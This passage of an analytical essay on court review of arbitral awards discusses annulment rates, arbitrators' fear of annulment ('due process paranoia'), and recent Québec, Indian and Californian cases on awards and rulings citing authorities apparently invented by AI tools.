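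A similar pattern appears within the French court system. French judges decide for themselves whether the arbitrators had jurisdiction, and challenges on this ground succeeded 15% of the time. Losing parties raised international public policy more often than any other ground, but it succeeded in only six of 137 attempts.

In the United States, some companies tried to widen review through arbitration clauses that called for courts to check awards for errors of fact or law. LeRoy and Feuille, in *The Revolving Door of Justice*, studied 152 employment awards that courts reviewed between 1977 and 2003 and compared this wider standard with the ordinary narrow one. Under the narrow grounds, trial-level courts vacated 12 of 151 awards (8%) and appeal courts rejected 16 of 118 (14%). Under the wider clauses, trial-level courts vacated one of five employment awards, but appeal courts vacated five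 of nine awards, and those nine included five commercial cases.

With only nine appeals, one different result would have moved the rate by 11 percentage points. The rate may also reflect who brought the challenges. Employers brought four of the five employment challenges under the wider clauses, and LeRoy and Feuille argue that the stronger party writes such a clause to give itself a second chance if it loses. Those employers could afford a serious challenge, which may have raised the success rate as much as the broader standard did. In 2008, the US Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* that parties cannot add by contract to the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for challenging an award.

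China's procedure lowers the refusal rate because a lower court that wants to refuse enforcement of a foreign award must report the case upward and get the Supreme People's Court's approval, which it does not need to enforce one. *The Practice of Recognizing and Enforcing Foreign Arbitral Awards by Chinese Courts* (China Justice Observer, 2018) describes Liu Jingdong's study of 81 cases from 2015 to 2017. The courts enforced 61 awards in full, refused three and partly refused four. The other 13 cases ended for reasons such as withdrawal or lack of jurisdiction.

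In two cases, lower courts intended to refuse enforcement on public policy grounds, but the Supreme People's Court disagreed. Otherwise there would presumably have been five full refusals instead of three. The requirement may also have prevented refusals that nobody can count, because a judge who expects to be overruled, or who wants to avoid the extra work, may enforce the award instead. Liu was deputy director of the Supreme People's Court division that handles these cases, so he knew the system well but was not an outside observer.

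The Chinese rule is a form of pre-approval, but it applies to the reviewing court, not the arbitrator. It makes refusals more consistent and protects winners from local judges who might favor a local company. It also reduces the chance that an arbitrator's mistake will have consequences. In 29 of the 81 cases, the losing party argued that it had not received proper notice or could not present its case, and the argument failed every time. The success rate alone does not show whether those arguments were all bad.

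### What a low refusal rate can mean

If courts rarely refuse to enforce awards, it may be because arbitrators make few serious errors, because courts overlook or tolerate errors, or because losers do not challenge the awards that contain them. The invented figures below describe three groups of 1,000 awards, one for each explanation.

| | Good conduct | Weak review | Missing challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
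| Awards with a serious error | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Challenges to those awards | 8 | 100 | 8 |
| Challenges to sound awards | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| All challenges | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Awards annulled, all with a serious error | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Serious errors left standing | 5 | 195 | 195 |

A researcher with full access to the court's files would count 100 challenges and five annulments each time, a success rate of 5%. She could not tell from these totals whether arbitrators had left five serious errors in place or 195.

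The table also shows why the 5.7% from the American dockets should not replace s, the chance that a court acts when the loser challenges a genuine error. In the column for good conduct, the court annulled five of the eight challenged awards that had a serious error, so s is 63%. Under weak review, s is 5%. The success rate is the same in both cases because it also depends on how many hopeless challenges losers bring. Reed Smith notes that some English challengers mainly want to delay payment, and the court takes about 419 days on average from the date of the award to decide a challenge. An arbitrator who reads that 94% of contested awards survive may therefore feel safer than she should if her own award cites cases that do not exist.

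To find out how many awards contain serious errors, researchers would have to include awards that nobody challenged. They could take a random sample and ask experts to compare each award with the evidence and legal arguments, without telling them which ones had gone to court. Even a sample of 200 would be useful, because the experts should find about two awards with serious errors if the rate is 1% and about 40 if it is 20%. Confidentiality is the main obstacle, but institutions hold copies of their awards, and the ICC data on compliance show that researchers can sometimes use them.

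The same experts could read a sample of challenges from court dockets, including those that ended without a published opinion, to tell whether courts review awards too weakly or losing parties fail to challenge them. If the experts thought 40 of 100 challenges were well founded and the courts had accepted only five, review would look weak. If the courts had accepted nearly all of the well-founded challenges but the sample of awards still contained many errors, the problem would be that losing parties had not challenged faulty awards. Researchers could then ask those parties whether they had noticed the errors and, if so, why they had not gone to court.

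The Global Legal Post reports that Hong Kong had significantly fewer cases than Singapore, and legal costs are one likely reason. Hong Kong courts presume that a party whose challenge fails should pay most of the other side's costs, while a party that defeats a challenge in Singapore usually recovers much less. The totals don't show whether Hong Kong's rule deterred hopeless challenges or sound ones, since a party that lost the arbitration and has a good case but little money may also decide not to risk it. Expert ratings of how strong the challenges were in both places would help to answer this.

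Changes in the success rate over time are a poor substitute. If courts become more willing to annul awards, losers will bring weaker cases, and the share that succeed may hardly move even though arbitrators face a greater threat. In Shavell's model, decision-makers stop just short of provoking an appeal, so the number of challenges may not reflect the threat either.

Even a complete set of error rates would not show that later review had made arbitrators careful. They might check their drafts out of conscience or because the parties pay them by the hour. To isolate the effect of review, researchers would need to measure errors before and after a change in the rules and compare the result with a seat where the rules stayed the same. They could study the English Arbitration Act 2025, which stops courts from fully rehearing most jurisdictional objections that the arbitrators have already considered.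 If arbitrators' rulings on jurisdiction became less accurate afterwards, while their other rulings did not, weaker review would be a likely cause. The experts would have to find those errors by reading the rulings, because courts will annul fewer awards when they examine objections less fully.

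## Checking whether fear of refusal makes arbitrators overcautious

English courts leave about 99% of awards undisturbed, yet many arbitration lawyers complain that arbitrators are too afraid of annulment. They call this "due process paranoia", due process being each party's right to a fair hearing. For example, one side asks for a third extension, offers new evidence days before the hearing, or wants the hearing postponed. The tribunal (the arbitrator or panel) thinks the request is unreasonable but grants it, delaying the other side, because a refusal might help the requesting side attack the award later.

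In *Due Process Paranoia*, on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, the arbitration lawyer Rémy Gerbay breaks the idea into three parts. The tribunal makes an overly cautious decision, believes it must do so to protect the award, and is wrong because it has overestimated the risk to the award. A tribunal that has judged the risk correctly is just being sensible. Surveys can help show whether tribunals are cautious and why, but only court decisions can show whether they overestimate the risk.

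### What the surveys measured

The *2015 International Arbitration Survey*, which Queen Mary University of London ran with the law firm White & Case, drew on 763 questionnaires and 105 interviews. It reported growing concern that tribunals seemed reluctant to act decisively for fear that a party would later claim it had not been able to present its case fully. Singapore's chief justice, Menon (2020), in *Dispelling due process paranoia*, adds that the problem came up in nearly all the interviews and that many arbitrators admitted it had influenced their own decisions. Those admissions are the survey's strongest evidence because the arbitrators were describing a fault of their own, whereas lawyers may call a tribunal timid simply because it gave their opponent more time. The survey did not establish how many decisions the fear had changed.

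Later surveys in the series have not measured this either. In White & Case's *2018 International Arbitration Survey* (2018), many users were still concerned, but some lawyers and arbitrators "vigorously contested" the idea, arguing that arbitrators should be confident of support from the courts at the seat. The survey suggested that the fear might be more common when the winner may need to enforce the award in a country with less supportive courts. White & Case's next survey (2021) reported that several respondents still found arbitrators too cautious. It concluded that arbitrators had enough powers but seemed reluctant to use them.

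White & Case's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), with 2,402 questionnaires, comes closest to measuring how common this overcaution is. In it, 23% of respondents chose arbitrators' failure to manage cases proactively as the behavior that most harms efficiency. But arbitrators may be passive for other reasons, and some interviewees said they were simply too busy. Answers also varied by role. Among lawyers, 28% blamed passive arbitrators, while 35% of arbitrators blamed lawyers for overloading cases with long submissions. The 23% figure therefore cannot show whether due process paranoia has become more or less common since 2015.

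The 2025 survey contains one clearer sign of fear. Almost half the respondents (49%) included early dismissal of hopeless claims among the procedures that would most improve efficiency. But many interviewees worried about due process, and some wanted courts to refuse to treat early dismissal alone as a reason to annul an award.

### What led courts to annul awards

Gerbay looked at English court decisions that cited section 33 of the Arbitration Act 1996, which requires arbitrators to act fairly and give each party a reasonable opportunity to put its case. He found more than 110 reported decisions from the Act's first two decades, and none of them set aside an award because the arbitrator had managed the case too firmly. The courts upheld awards by arbitrators who refused to adjourn a hearing, refused to hold one at all, or held one by telephone in the absence of a party that knew about it.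 They even upheld an award by an arbitrator who had struck out a claim because the claimant delayed disclosing documents by five years.

English courts did annul awards for other breaches of section 33. Most often, the arbitrators had relied on matters that were not before the parties. They also commonly acted without warning, for example by departing from a procedure they had already set. A party that is refused an extension has at least been able to argue for it, whereas a party cannot answer a point it first sees in the award.

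The number 110 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because many of those decisions did not concern firm case management. Gerbay names ten that did. If courts accepted one such challenge in four, all ten would still fail about 6% of the time. But legal publishers tend to favor cases in which a challenge succeeded, so they would probably have reported such an annulment. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2016), Gerbay and Badar Al Raisi also reviewed foreign awards that English courts had refused to enforce, and found that none of the refusals arose from overly firm case management.

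Some apparent confirmations of Gerbay's finding may not be independent. The law firm CMS cites a review of English cases by Constantine Partasides and Ben Prewett that also found no such annulments, but according to Menon's footnotes, their chapter cites Gerbay. A 2021 Ukrainian Bar Association presentation reports that one of 112 due process challenges succeeded in England and Wales. That figure is hard to reconcile with Gerbay's finding of "no shortage" of awards set aside for breaches of section 33, and it may be a garbled version of his count.

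Evidence from other countries is similar. In *Due Process Paranoia and the Procedural Judgement Rule*, Berger and Jensen (2016) compared national courts and found that the courts rarely interfere with arbitrators' procedural decisions. Menon quotes their description of a "remarkable gorge" between the risk that arbitrators perceive and what courts do. He also cites a 2018 International Bar Association report on 13 jurisdictions, which called the fear of annulment "largely exaggerated". In addition, he cites an observation that no Stockholm award in modern times had been set aside for procedural irregularity.

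However, a tribunal that is firm with the parties can still have its award annulled. In 2016 the Paris Court of Appeal annulled an award against Iraq in a dispute with two German companies. The arbitration had begun seven months after the 2003 invasion, when Iraq could no longer reach its files or find its witnesses. The tribunal gave Iraq an extension of no more than three months and then decided the case on the companies' evidence alone.

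### The Jaguar case

In *China Machine New Energy Corp v Jaguar Energy Guatemala LLC and another* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal tried to tell arbitrators more precisely how firm they could be. The dispute concerned a power plant in Guatemala with a contract price of about $450 million. The owners had terminated the contract and claimed the cost of finishing the plant, and the contractor needed their documents to challenge the amount. At first the tribunal let only the contractor's outside lawyers and experts see the sensitive documents. It later extended the deadline for an important expert report to the date the contractor had asked for, but refused a second extension requested on the eve of that deadline. The contractor lost and asked the courts to set the award aside.

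The court dismissed the appeal. It held that a judge should ask whether the tribunal's conduct was "within the range of what a reasonable and fair-minded tribunal" might have done, even if the judge would have acted differently. The judge should consider only what the tribunal knew at the time. A party that thinks the process has become fatally unfair must say so then, rather than wait to see who wins, and should ordinarily ask the tribunal to suspend the case until it has fixed the problem.

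In the Singapore judgment, Menon warned that misuse of due process complaints can lead to "defensive procedural decision-making". Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Judicial Support against Due Process Paranoia in International Arbitration* (2020) reports that the Malaysian High Court has noted the same threat. Menon gave his lecture against due process paranoia later that year, so he was partly defending his own court's approach.

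The case also shows why an arbitrator might fear a challenge that is certain to fail. The contractor went to court in 2016 and the litigation ended in February 2020, so the owners spent about four years defending an award that nobody had managed to fault. The public judgment describes the tribunal's decisions in detail. Gerbay lists this kind of publicity among arbitrators' reasons for caution, along with the risk that an annoyed party will try to remove them for bias. But the challenge does not seem to have hurt the tribunal's chairman, Douglas Jones. Singapore announced his appointment as an international judge of its commercial court while the appeal was still pending.

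### How small risks come to carry too much weight

The earlier calculation of the incentive to check a draft multiplied the arbitrator's possible loss by its actual probability. Prospect theory, a model of how people decide under risk, replaces that probability with the weight a person gives it. People tend to give unlikely events too much weight, which psychologists call the possibility effect. According to Metsch and Gerbay (2020), in *Prospect Theory and due process paranoia*, this probably leads arbitrators to overweight the risk of losing an award and helps explain why they give in to complaints about due process.

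Suppose refusing an extension adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of annulment, but the arbitrator acts as if it adds 2 points. As before, suppose an annulment would cost the parties $200,000 and the arbitrator $100,000 in future work. The figures below are invented.

| | Cost of granting the extension | Expected loss from refusing, at 0.1% | The same loss, at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties together | $10,000 | $200 | $4,000 |
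| The arbitrator | $500 | $100 | $2,000 |

An arbitrator who weighs the risk of annulment accurately refuses the extension, because granting it would be worse for her than refusing. If she treats the risk as 2%, she grants it. Either way, the parties together would be better off if she refused. Gerbay says that arbitrators often justify caution by saying that a delay costs the parties less than a second arbitration. In this example, that argument works only if refusing the extension adds at least 5 percentage points to the chance of annulment.

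Because of the possibility effect, a regulator who relies on backstop review may be able to influence people with fewer reviews than the standard calculation suggests. But if people respond mainly to the fact that a penalty is possible, doubling the number of reviews may add little deterrence. Telling arbitrators that the risk is tiny may not reassure them much either. A rule that certain decisions can never lead to annulment might reassure them more, because it would remove the possibility altogether. Berger and Jensen propose something similar, a "safe harbour" for decisions about how to manage a case.

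Arbitrators may also be overcautious even when they judge the risk correctly. If the arbitrator in the example bills by the hour and has time to spare, the extension costs her nothing, so even an expected loss of $100 is reason enough to grant it. She may also want both sides' lawyers to appoint her again. Researchers could compare arbitrators on hourly and flat fees. If both groups grant extensions equally often, overestimated risk becomes a more likely explanation than pay.

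Much of the evidence for the prospect-theory account comes from the same few people. Rutger Metsch was the research fellow on the 2015 survey, and Gerbay reviewed the English cases. They may still be right, but their article doesn't independently confirm the survey. They also apply a general finding about human judgment to arbitrators, who are experienced professionals and may be less prone to the error.

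### Whether caution keeps annulments rare

Courts may annul few awards over firm case management because arbitrators are cautious. Suppose parties make 1,000 requests for more time, of which 100 are justified. Tribunals grant all 100 and another 700 that are weak, and refuse the 200 worst. If courts then uphold every refusal, we learn that tribunals can safely refuse the worst requests, but not what would happen if they refused half of the other 800, including some of the justified ones. The Iraqi case suggests that courts would annul some of the resulting awards.

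Some of the refusals courts upheld were harder decisions, however. The Singapore judgment describes an English case, *ASM Shipping v TTMI*, in which a party's lead lawyer became unavailable for personal reasons and the tribunal refused to adjourn. The judge accepted that the choice was not easy but found nothing wrong with it. Arbitrators therefore seem to have some room to be firmer, although the cases do not show how much. Researchers could look for the limit by comparing Singapore tribunals before and after the Jaguar judgment. If tribunals began to refuse more requests and successful challenges did not increase, much of the earlier caution was probably unnecessary.

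It is also unclear how much delay such caution causes. *Due Process Paranoia: Need We Be Cruel to Be Kind*, an article in the Journal of International Arbitration, calls attempts by parties or their lawyers to rig the process "fortunately rare". But a tribunal can also be too generous to a party acting in good faith, and those cases are harder to count.

Giving in to a request can also put the award at risk. *Due Process Paranoia: When the Safeguard Metamorphoses into the Threat*, a later post on the Kluwer blog, cites a case in which a Dutch appeal court upheld an annulment because the tribunal had admitted late evidence without letting the other side answer it. The post acknowledges that fear of annulment did not cause the mistake in that case. Still, a tribunal that admits late evidence to protect its award may also need to allow time for a reply, which adds delay.

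### Fear of the wrong mistake

The arbitrators who admitted to being influenced were responding to a sanction that courts rarely impose, so even infrequent review can change conduct. But they changed the conduct they believed courts would punish, granting extensions even though English courts had not annulled awards for refusing them. Courts more often annulled awards because an arbitrator had relied on something the parties never had a chance to answer, which extra time before the hearing does not prevent.

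An AI draft could introduce this fault. An arbitrator may worry about it less than she worries about deadlines, because a lawyer who wants an extension can remind her that the award is at risk, but nobody does so when she reads a draft alone. News of each annulment could serve as the reminder. Gerbay likewise thinks that the remedy for due process paranoia is better information about what courts do. It has not obviously worked for deadlines yet, since respondents still complained of overcautious arbitrators in 2021, five years after his review.

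## How courts have treated awards and rulings written with AI

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award that cited authorities an AI tool had apparently invented, and in July the Supreme Court of India set aside two tribunals' rulings with the same fault. A federal court in California had dismissed a third challenge in December 2025 without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether such use would matter. Three cases are too few to show how often courts will act, but the judges' reasons indicate which faults a losing party can prove and how much risk those faults pose to an arbitrator.

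### The Québec award

Centre de Santé Osman, the clinic in the Québec dispute, housed adults on behalf of a public health authority in Montreal. It claimed CAD 1,225,000 for August 2019 to July 2022, the period before its first resident arrived. The authority refused to pay in 2021. Under a national agreement, the clinic had 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement, but its association gave notice only in August 2024, nearly three years after the refusal.

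The clinic and the association argued that the 90-day limit was void because the legal time limit for bringing a claim was three years, and Québec's Civil Code does not let a contract change it. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, upheld the 90-day limit and dismissed the claim without hearing the rest of the case.

The arbitrator's analysis relied on five authorities: an article by a legal scholar, two Court of Appeal judgments, one Superior Court judgment and an earlier arbitral award. The Quebec Superior Court found that none of them existed. The reference numbers for the three judgments led to unrelated cases. The arbitrator had cited the award as an example of a 30-day limit in a contract, but the nearest real match was a labor tribunal's decision about a 30-day limit in the Labor Code. He cited real cases only where he summarized the parties' arguments.

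The judge, Martin Sheehan, held in paragraph 55 that he could not review the arbitrator's reading of the law, even if it was wrong. The award would therefore probably have stood if Jeanniot had cited five real cases and misunderstood all of them. Sheehan also noted that the Court of Appeal had enforced a 120-day notice requirement in a construction case and found no conflict with the Civil Code. Another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently, but the award's result was at least defensible.

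The award was annulled because of how the arbitrator had reached the result. Québec law lets a court annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the applicable procedure. The health authority objected that the list of grounds doesn't mention AI. The judge agreed but did not think this settled the matter. The parties had chosen an arbitrator and were entitled to a decision by him. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations confidential, and they often discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. The judge therefore held that an arbitrator may not delegate the writing of a decision to anyone else or to an AI tool. Arbitrators may use clerks, research assistants or translation help as long as they remain responsible for the text.

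### Proving delegation without an expert

The health authority also argued that, without expert evidence, the court could not find that the arbitrator had used AI, or even that the authorities he cited were fictitious. The judge answered that the clinic only had to show this was more likely than not. Anyone could follow the references and see that they led elsewhere, and Québec's legal information service had confirmed that the cited arbitral award did not exist. Because every authority in the analysis was fictitious, the judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his decision and failed to check the result.

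This makes a challenge over invented authorities fairly easy to prove. The worked example in the second section assumed that the losing party would notice such a fault half the time. The clinic and its association found the fault in their case in time to meet the deadline for a challenge.

It is less certain that the false citations show delegation to AI. Jeanniot told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review that he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and did not intend it to change the substance. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that he "relied in good faith" on the service and did not check what it added. The judgment doesn't mention this account. Jeanniot has an obvious interest in giving it, but it explains the evidence as well as the theory that AI wrote the whole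 award does, since both would produce a confident text with false footnotes.

If Jeanniot is right, he did not delegate the decision, and the invented cases cannot have led him to it. They may still have mattered, because an arbitrator who finds no support for a decision has a reason to reconsider it. Jeanniot lost that chance because the tool made up the support. Under the ruling, an arbitrator who puts unchecked citations at the center of an award risks being found to have delegated the decision, even if she wrote every sentence herself.

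### When a false citation matters

The judge explained in paragraphs 117 to 121 that a false reference or the use of AI for drafting does not automatically invalidate an award, since the use may have been minimal or may have concerned a minor issue. The court should weigh the nature of the breach, the damage to the integrity of the proceedings and the effect on the award. Here the false authorities were central to the reasoning, so a party could reasonably believe that a closer look at the case law would have made the arbitrator reconsider. The judge concluded that the breach had probably had a significant effect on the outcome.

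The clinic did not have to show that it would have won. Most courts applying the equivalent ground in the New York Convention also use some form of materiality test. Some require the losing party to show that the outcome would have been different, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. The clinic might have failed that stricter test, because the Court of Appeal had already accepted a similar notice requirement.

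According to paragraph 119, a court with wider powers, such as an appeal court, might uphold a decision despite a procedural breach if it found no error in the result. A judge who may not examine the merits can only annul the award or let it stand. He can't uphold it on the ground that the arbitrator was right for reasons the arbitrator failed to give. Narrow review therefore makes annulments rare but can also make them more wasteful, because the new arbitrator may dismiss the clinic's claim again, this time citing real cases.

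Kluwer Arbitration Blog says the case appears to be the first in which a state court set aside an AI-drafted award. Neither the blog nor Mayer Brown mentions an appeal. The ruling was made by one trial judge, and courts elsewhere are free to ignore it. Foreign judges may still find the reasoning useful, because the Québec provision closely follows the Convention and the Model Law.

### The challenge that never reached the AI question

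John LaPaglia bought PC games on Steam, Valve's online store. He took Valve to arbitration, claiming that it had used a monopoly to raise prices and had sold him a defective game. An arbitrator appointed by the American Arbitration Association ruled for Valve in January 2025. Three months later, in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to cancel the award. He alleged that the arbitrator had combined his case with those of 22 other customers without his consent, refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

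The evidence of AI use was circumstantial. According to the petition, the arbitrator told the parties during a break that he had used ChatGPT to write an article for his aviation club, and he also said he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos Islands. The hearing lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. He issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, on the day he was due to leave. The award did not address the claim about the defective game, and it included statements about the games industry that neither side had put in evidence, such as that the gaming platform Roblox had done well with horror content. A law clerk showed ChatGPT the paragraph about Roblox, and ChatGPT replied that features such as awkward phrasing and redundancy suggested AI had written it.

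That reply is weak evidence, because people in a hurry also write awkwardly and repeat themselves. The short interval could equally mean that the arbitrator worked through the holidays. The outside facts are better evidence that something went wrong, but he could have taken them from memory or a web search. If he relied on them without telling the parties, that may have been unfair whether or not he used AI. LaPaglia might have had a stronger case if he had focused less on who wrote the award and more on losing the chance to answer those facts, which he could prove from the transcript.

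*Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces Valve's reply. Valve called the ChatGPT exchange the only purported evidence of AI drafting. It added that the lawyer who represented LaPaglia in the arbitration had recently been sanctioned by another arbitrator for AI-fabricated citations. The petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that does not contain it.

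The court dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction. A federal court can hear such a petition only if the petition itself raises a question of federal law, or if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. LaPaglia's original claim involved federal antitrust law, but the Supreme Court had held in *Badgerow v. Walters* that judges may not use the original dispute to establish jurisdiction over such a petition, as the College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026* (2026) explains. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the amount in dispute was also too small. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) notes that the judge did not rule on the allegations about AI.

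This gap in review affects the disputes in which AI drafting saves the most relative to the amount at stake. The American Arbitration Association's AI drafting tool, for instance, handles low-value construction cases. A party that loses a small case can turn to state court, but if it files in the wrong court first, it may miss the three-month deadline before finding out. The Supreme Court has since made an exception for some of these cases. According to the College of Commercial Arbitrators, the Court ruled unanimously that a federal court keeps its jurisdiction if the case began there before going to arbitration.

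American courts have therefore not decided whether AI drafting can invalidate an award. LaPaglia relied on a 2016 decision in which a federal appeals court vacated an award because an unqualified impostor had sat on the panel, even though nobody could tell whether he had influenced the other arbitrators. A judge who treated an AI tool like the impostor might not require proof that it changed the result. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone "would be enough" to invalidate an award. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, but Horton thinks a categorical ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

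### India's rule that any invented material is fatal

In the Indian case, a bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed an unpaid loan, and the tribunal agreed in August 2024. One of the company's suspended directors, Pooja Ramesh Singh, appealed, arguing that corporate restructuring had moved the liability to another company. The appeal tribunal rejected this argument in September 2025 because the guarantee expressly survived any merger. In its ruling, the appeal tribunal repeated the six precedents the first tribunal had relied on.

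In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), Singh's lawyer then told the Supreme Court of India that the precedents were false. The judges looked up all six. Three did not exist. Two were real cases but did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal had attributed to them. The sixth citation led to a real judgment under a different name, which also lacked the quoted paragraph. The bank said that its lawyers had cited none of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

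The court set aside both rulings on 2 July 2026. It declared that no decision can stand if "an iota" of invented material played any part in reaching it, directly or indirectly. The judges compared invented precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, because nobody notices the harm until it is too late. They sent the case back to the first tribunal without expressing a view on who should win and asked it to decide within about two weeks.

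These were rulings by public tribunals, and the Supreme Court was hearing an appeal, so it had far more freedom than a court reviewing an award. The judgment refers to decisions of a "court or an adjudicating authority" and doesn't mention arbitration. The court had published draft regulations on AI a month earlier, and Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* asks whether they could shape arbitration too. Indian judges might hesitate to apply the iota rule to awards, because they would have to cancel some even though the false material had not affected the result.

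The case also suggests that losing parties overlook false citations more often than the Québec case implies. According to the judgment, Singh's arguments before the appeal tribunal concerned the restructuring and the guarantee. The appeal failed more than a year after the first ruling, and the appeal tribunal copied out the list without noticing anything wrong. The first level of review therefore missed a fault that anyone with a legal database could have found.

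### What each test rewards and wastes

Under the Québec test, an arbitrator has most reason to check the authorities that are central to her argument. The Indian rule gives her a reason to check all of them, including one in a footnote that the award doesn't need. The hypothetical figures below show how large the difference can be. Suppose each unchecked citation has a 1% chance of being false, checking reduces this to 0.1%, and two citations in each award are central.

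| | Chance that at least one citation is false | Chance that a central citation is false |
|---|---|---|
| 20 citations, unchecked | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 20 citations, checked | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 citations, unchecked | 4.9% | 2.0% |

The middle column gives the risk of annulment under the Indian rule, and the last column gives the risk under a simple version of the Québec test, assuming that losing parties find and challenge every fatal fault. As before, suppose an annulment costs the arbitrator $100,000 in future work. Checking all 20 citations is then worth about $16,000 to her under the Indian rule and about $1,800 under the Québec test. But under the Indian rule she can also gain about $13,000 by deleting 15 citations and checking nothing. Under the Québec test, those deletions would gain her nothing if the two central citations remain. Zero tolerance therefore encourages arbitrators to check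 carefully, but also to give the parties fewer authorities to examine.

Zero tolerance, which annuls any award with a false citation, is expensive if arbitrators ignore it. In 1,000 unchecked awards with 20 citations each, it would annul about 182, compared with 20 under the Québec test. The other 162 would have no false citation on a central point, and rehearing them at $200,000 each would cost the parties about $32 million. If arbitrators respond by checking their citations, the rule would annul only about 20 awards. A legislator who prefers zero tolerance therefore needs to be fairly sure that arbitrators will hear about the rule and act on it.

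A different drawback of the Québec test is that nobody can be sure in advance which citations a court will consider central. All five of Jeanniot's authorities were false, and the judge called his own conclusion "inevitable" for that reason. He did not say what he would have done if two of the authorities had been real. An arbitrator might protect an award by adding one real case beside each doubtful one. A judge applying the test also has to decide how much the false authority mattered to the reasoning, which is close to the merits review that the law forbids.

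A strict rule could even help the party responsible for the false citation. If a lawyer cites an invented case and the tribunal relies on it, but the lawyer's client still loses, the client could ask for the decision to be set aside because it contains false material. The Indian judgment treats citing unverified authorities as misconduct by the lawyer, but it contains no exception for this situation. Whoever drafts such a rule could add one by barring parties from challenging a decision over false material they introduced themselves.

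Both rules can cancel correct decisions. In the Indian case, the appeal tribunal said that nobody had denied the debt or the default. A new decision may still be worthwhile, because a losing party has little reason to trust a ruling based on fictitious precedents, even if the result is sensible. But if the only aim is to prevent wrong outcomes, a court would do better to check whether real law supports the result, which courts reviewing awards are usually not allowed to do.

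### How a challenge might run in England and France

Mayer Brown expects English courts to deal with AI in awards through existing rules on unfairness. An arbitrator who relies on a false authority that neither party has seen may breach the duty under section 33 of the Arbitration Act to let each side put its case. The loser could then challenge the award for serious irregularity under section 68. In the 2019 case *P v D*, the High Court set aside an award because the tribunal had made a finding on a point that nobody had put to the relevant witness.

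The loser would also have to show substantial injustice, meaning that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. The clinic would probably have found this test harder to meet than the Québec one. It could have argued that another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently, but its opponent would have replied that real case law supported the deadline. The low success rate of section 68 complaints suggests that English judges would examine the point closely. Most parties to international cases in London exclude appeals on points of law under section 69, so they could not argue instead that the arbitrator had misread the law.

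The position changes if the false authority came from the opposing party's lawyers. Section 73, the English rule that a party must object in time, excuses a late objection only if the party could not have discovered the problem earlier with reasonable diligence. Looking up a citation takes only minutes, so Mayer Brown sees a real risk that courts will bar objections from a party that failed to check its opponent's authorities. The firm thinks section 73 cannot apply where the tribunal itself adds false authorities to the final award.

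Section 73 gives each side a reason to check the other's citations before the arbitrator relies on them, while errors are still easy to correct. It may also affect a party in LaPaglia's position. If his lawyers had heard an English arbitrator talk about using ChatGPT, a judge might have questioned why they did not immediately ask whether the arbitrator planned to use it for the award.

If the opponent knew that the authorities were false, the loser could allege fraud under section 68(2)(g) but would need convincing evidence of deliberate deception. A lawyer who trusted an AI tool without checking its output was careless, which isn't enough to prove fraud.

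According to Mayer Brown, French courts could annul an award involving AI on three grounds. The first is that the arbitrator failed to respect her mandate, if the losing party shows that AI in effect made the decision. Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure supports this argument by reserving the arbitrator's role for a natural person. The second is that the award relied on decisive AI-generated material that the parties had no chance to debate. The third is public policy, by analogy with cases in which a party deceived the tribunal with forged documents.

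The rules have changed since the firm wrote in May 2026. The French Ministry of Justice's *Circulaire de présentation du décret n° 2026-741 du 6 août 2026* (2026) presents a decree that clarifies and modernizes arbitral procedure. An earlier consultation draft (French Ministry of Justice, 2025) proposed specifying in Article 1450 who may act as an arbitrator in domestic cases. Anyone bringing a challenge in France should therefore check the article's current wording before relying on it.

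In France, as in Québec, delegation is harder to prove than reliance on material the parties never saw. The loser can show such reliance by comparing the award with the file. The clinic had argued that the arbitrator violated its right to be heard, but it withdrew that argument at the hearing and won on delegation.

### What a reviewing court can see

The faults below run roughly from the easiest for a loser to prove to the hardest.

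| Fault in the award or ruling | How the loser could find it | What a court might do |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | Search for the reference | Annulled in Québec because central; always fatal under the Indian rule |
| The case exists but the quoted passage does not | Open the case and look for the passage | Fatal under the Indian rule; elsewhere probably depends on its importance |
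| The award relies on a fact outside the record | Compare the award with the evidence | Possible ground in England and France if it mattered |
| The case is real but does not support the point | Read the whole case | Usually an error of law, so no review |
| The award misjudges the evidence | Work through the evidence again | Usually an error on the merits, so no review |
| The arbitrator signed plausible reasoning without reading it | Obtain an admission, drafts or computer records | Could count as delegation, but the loser can rarely prove it |

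Half of the false precedents in the Indian case would pass a check that only confirmed the reference led to a real case. An arbitrator who wants to avoid annulment therefore has to open each source and find the cited passage. She can do that without considering whether the case supports the argument or whether the argument answers the parties' dispute.

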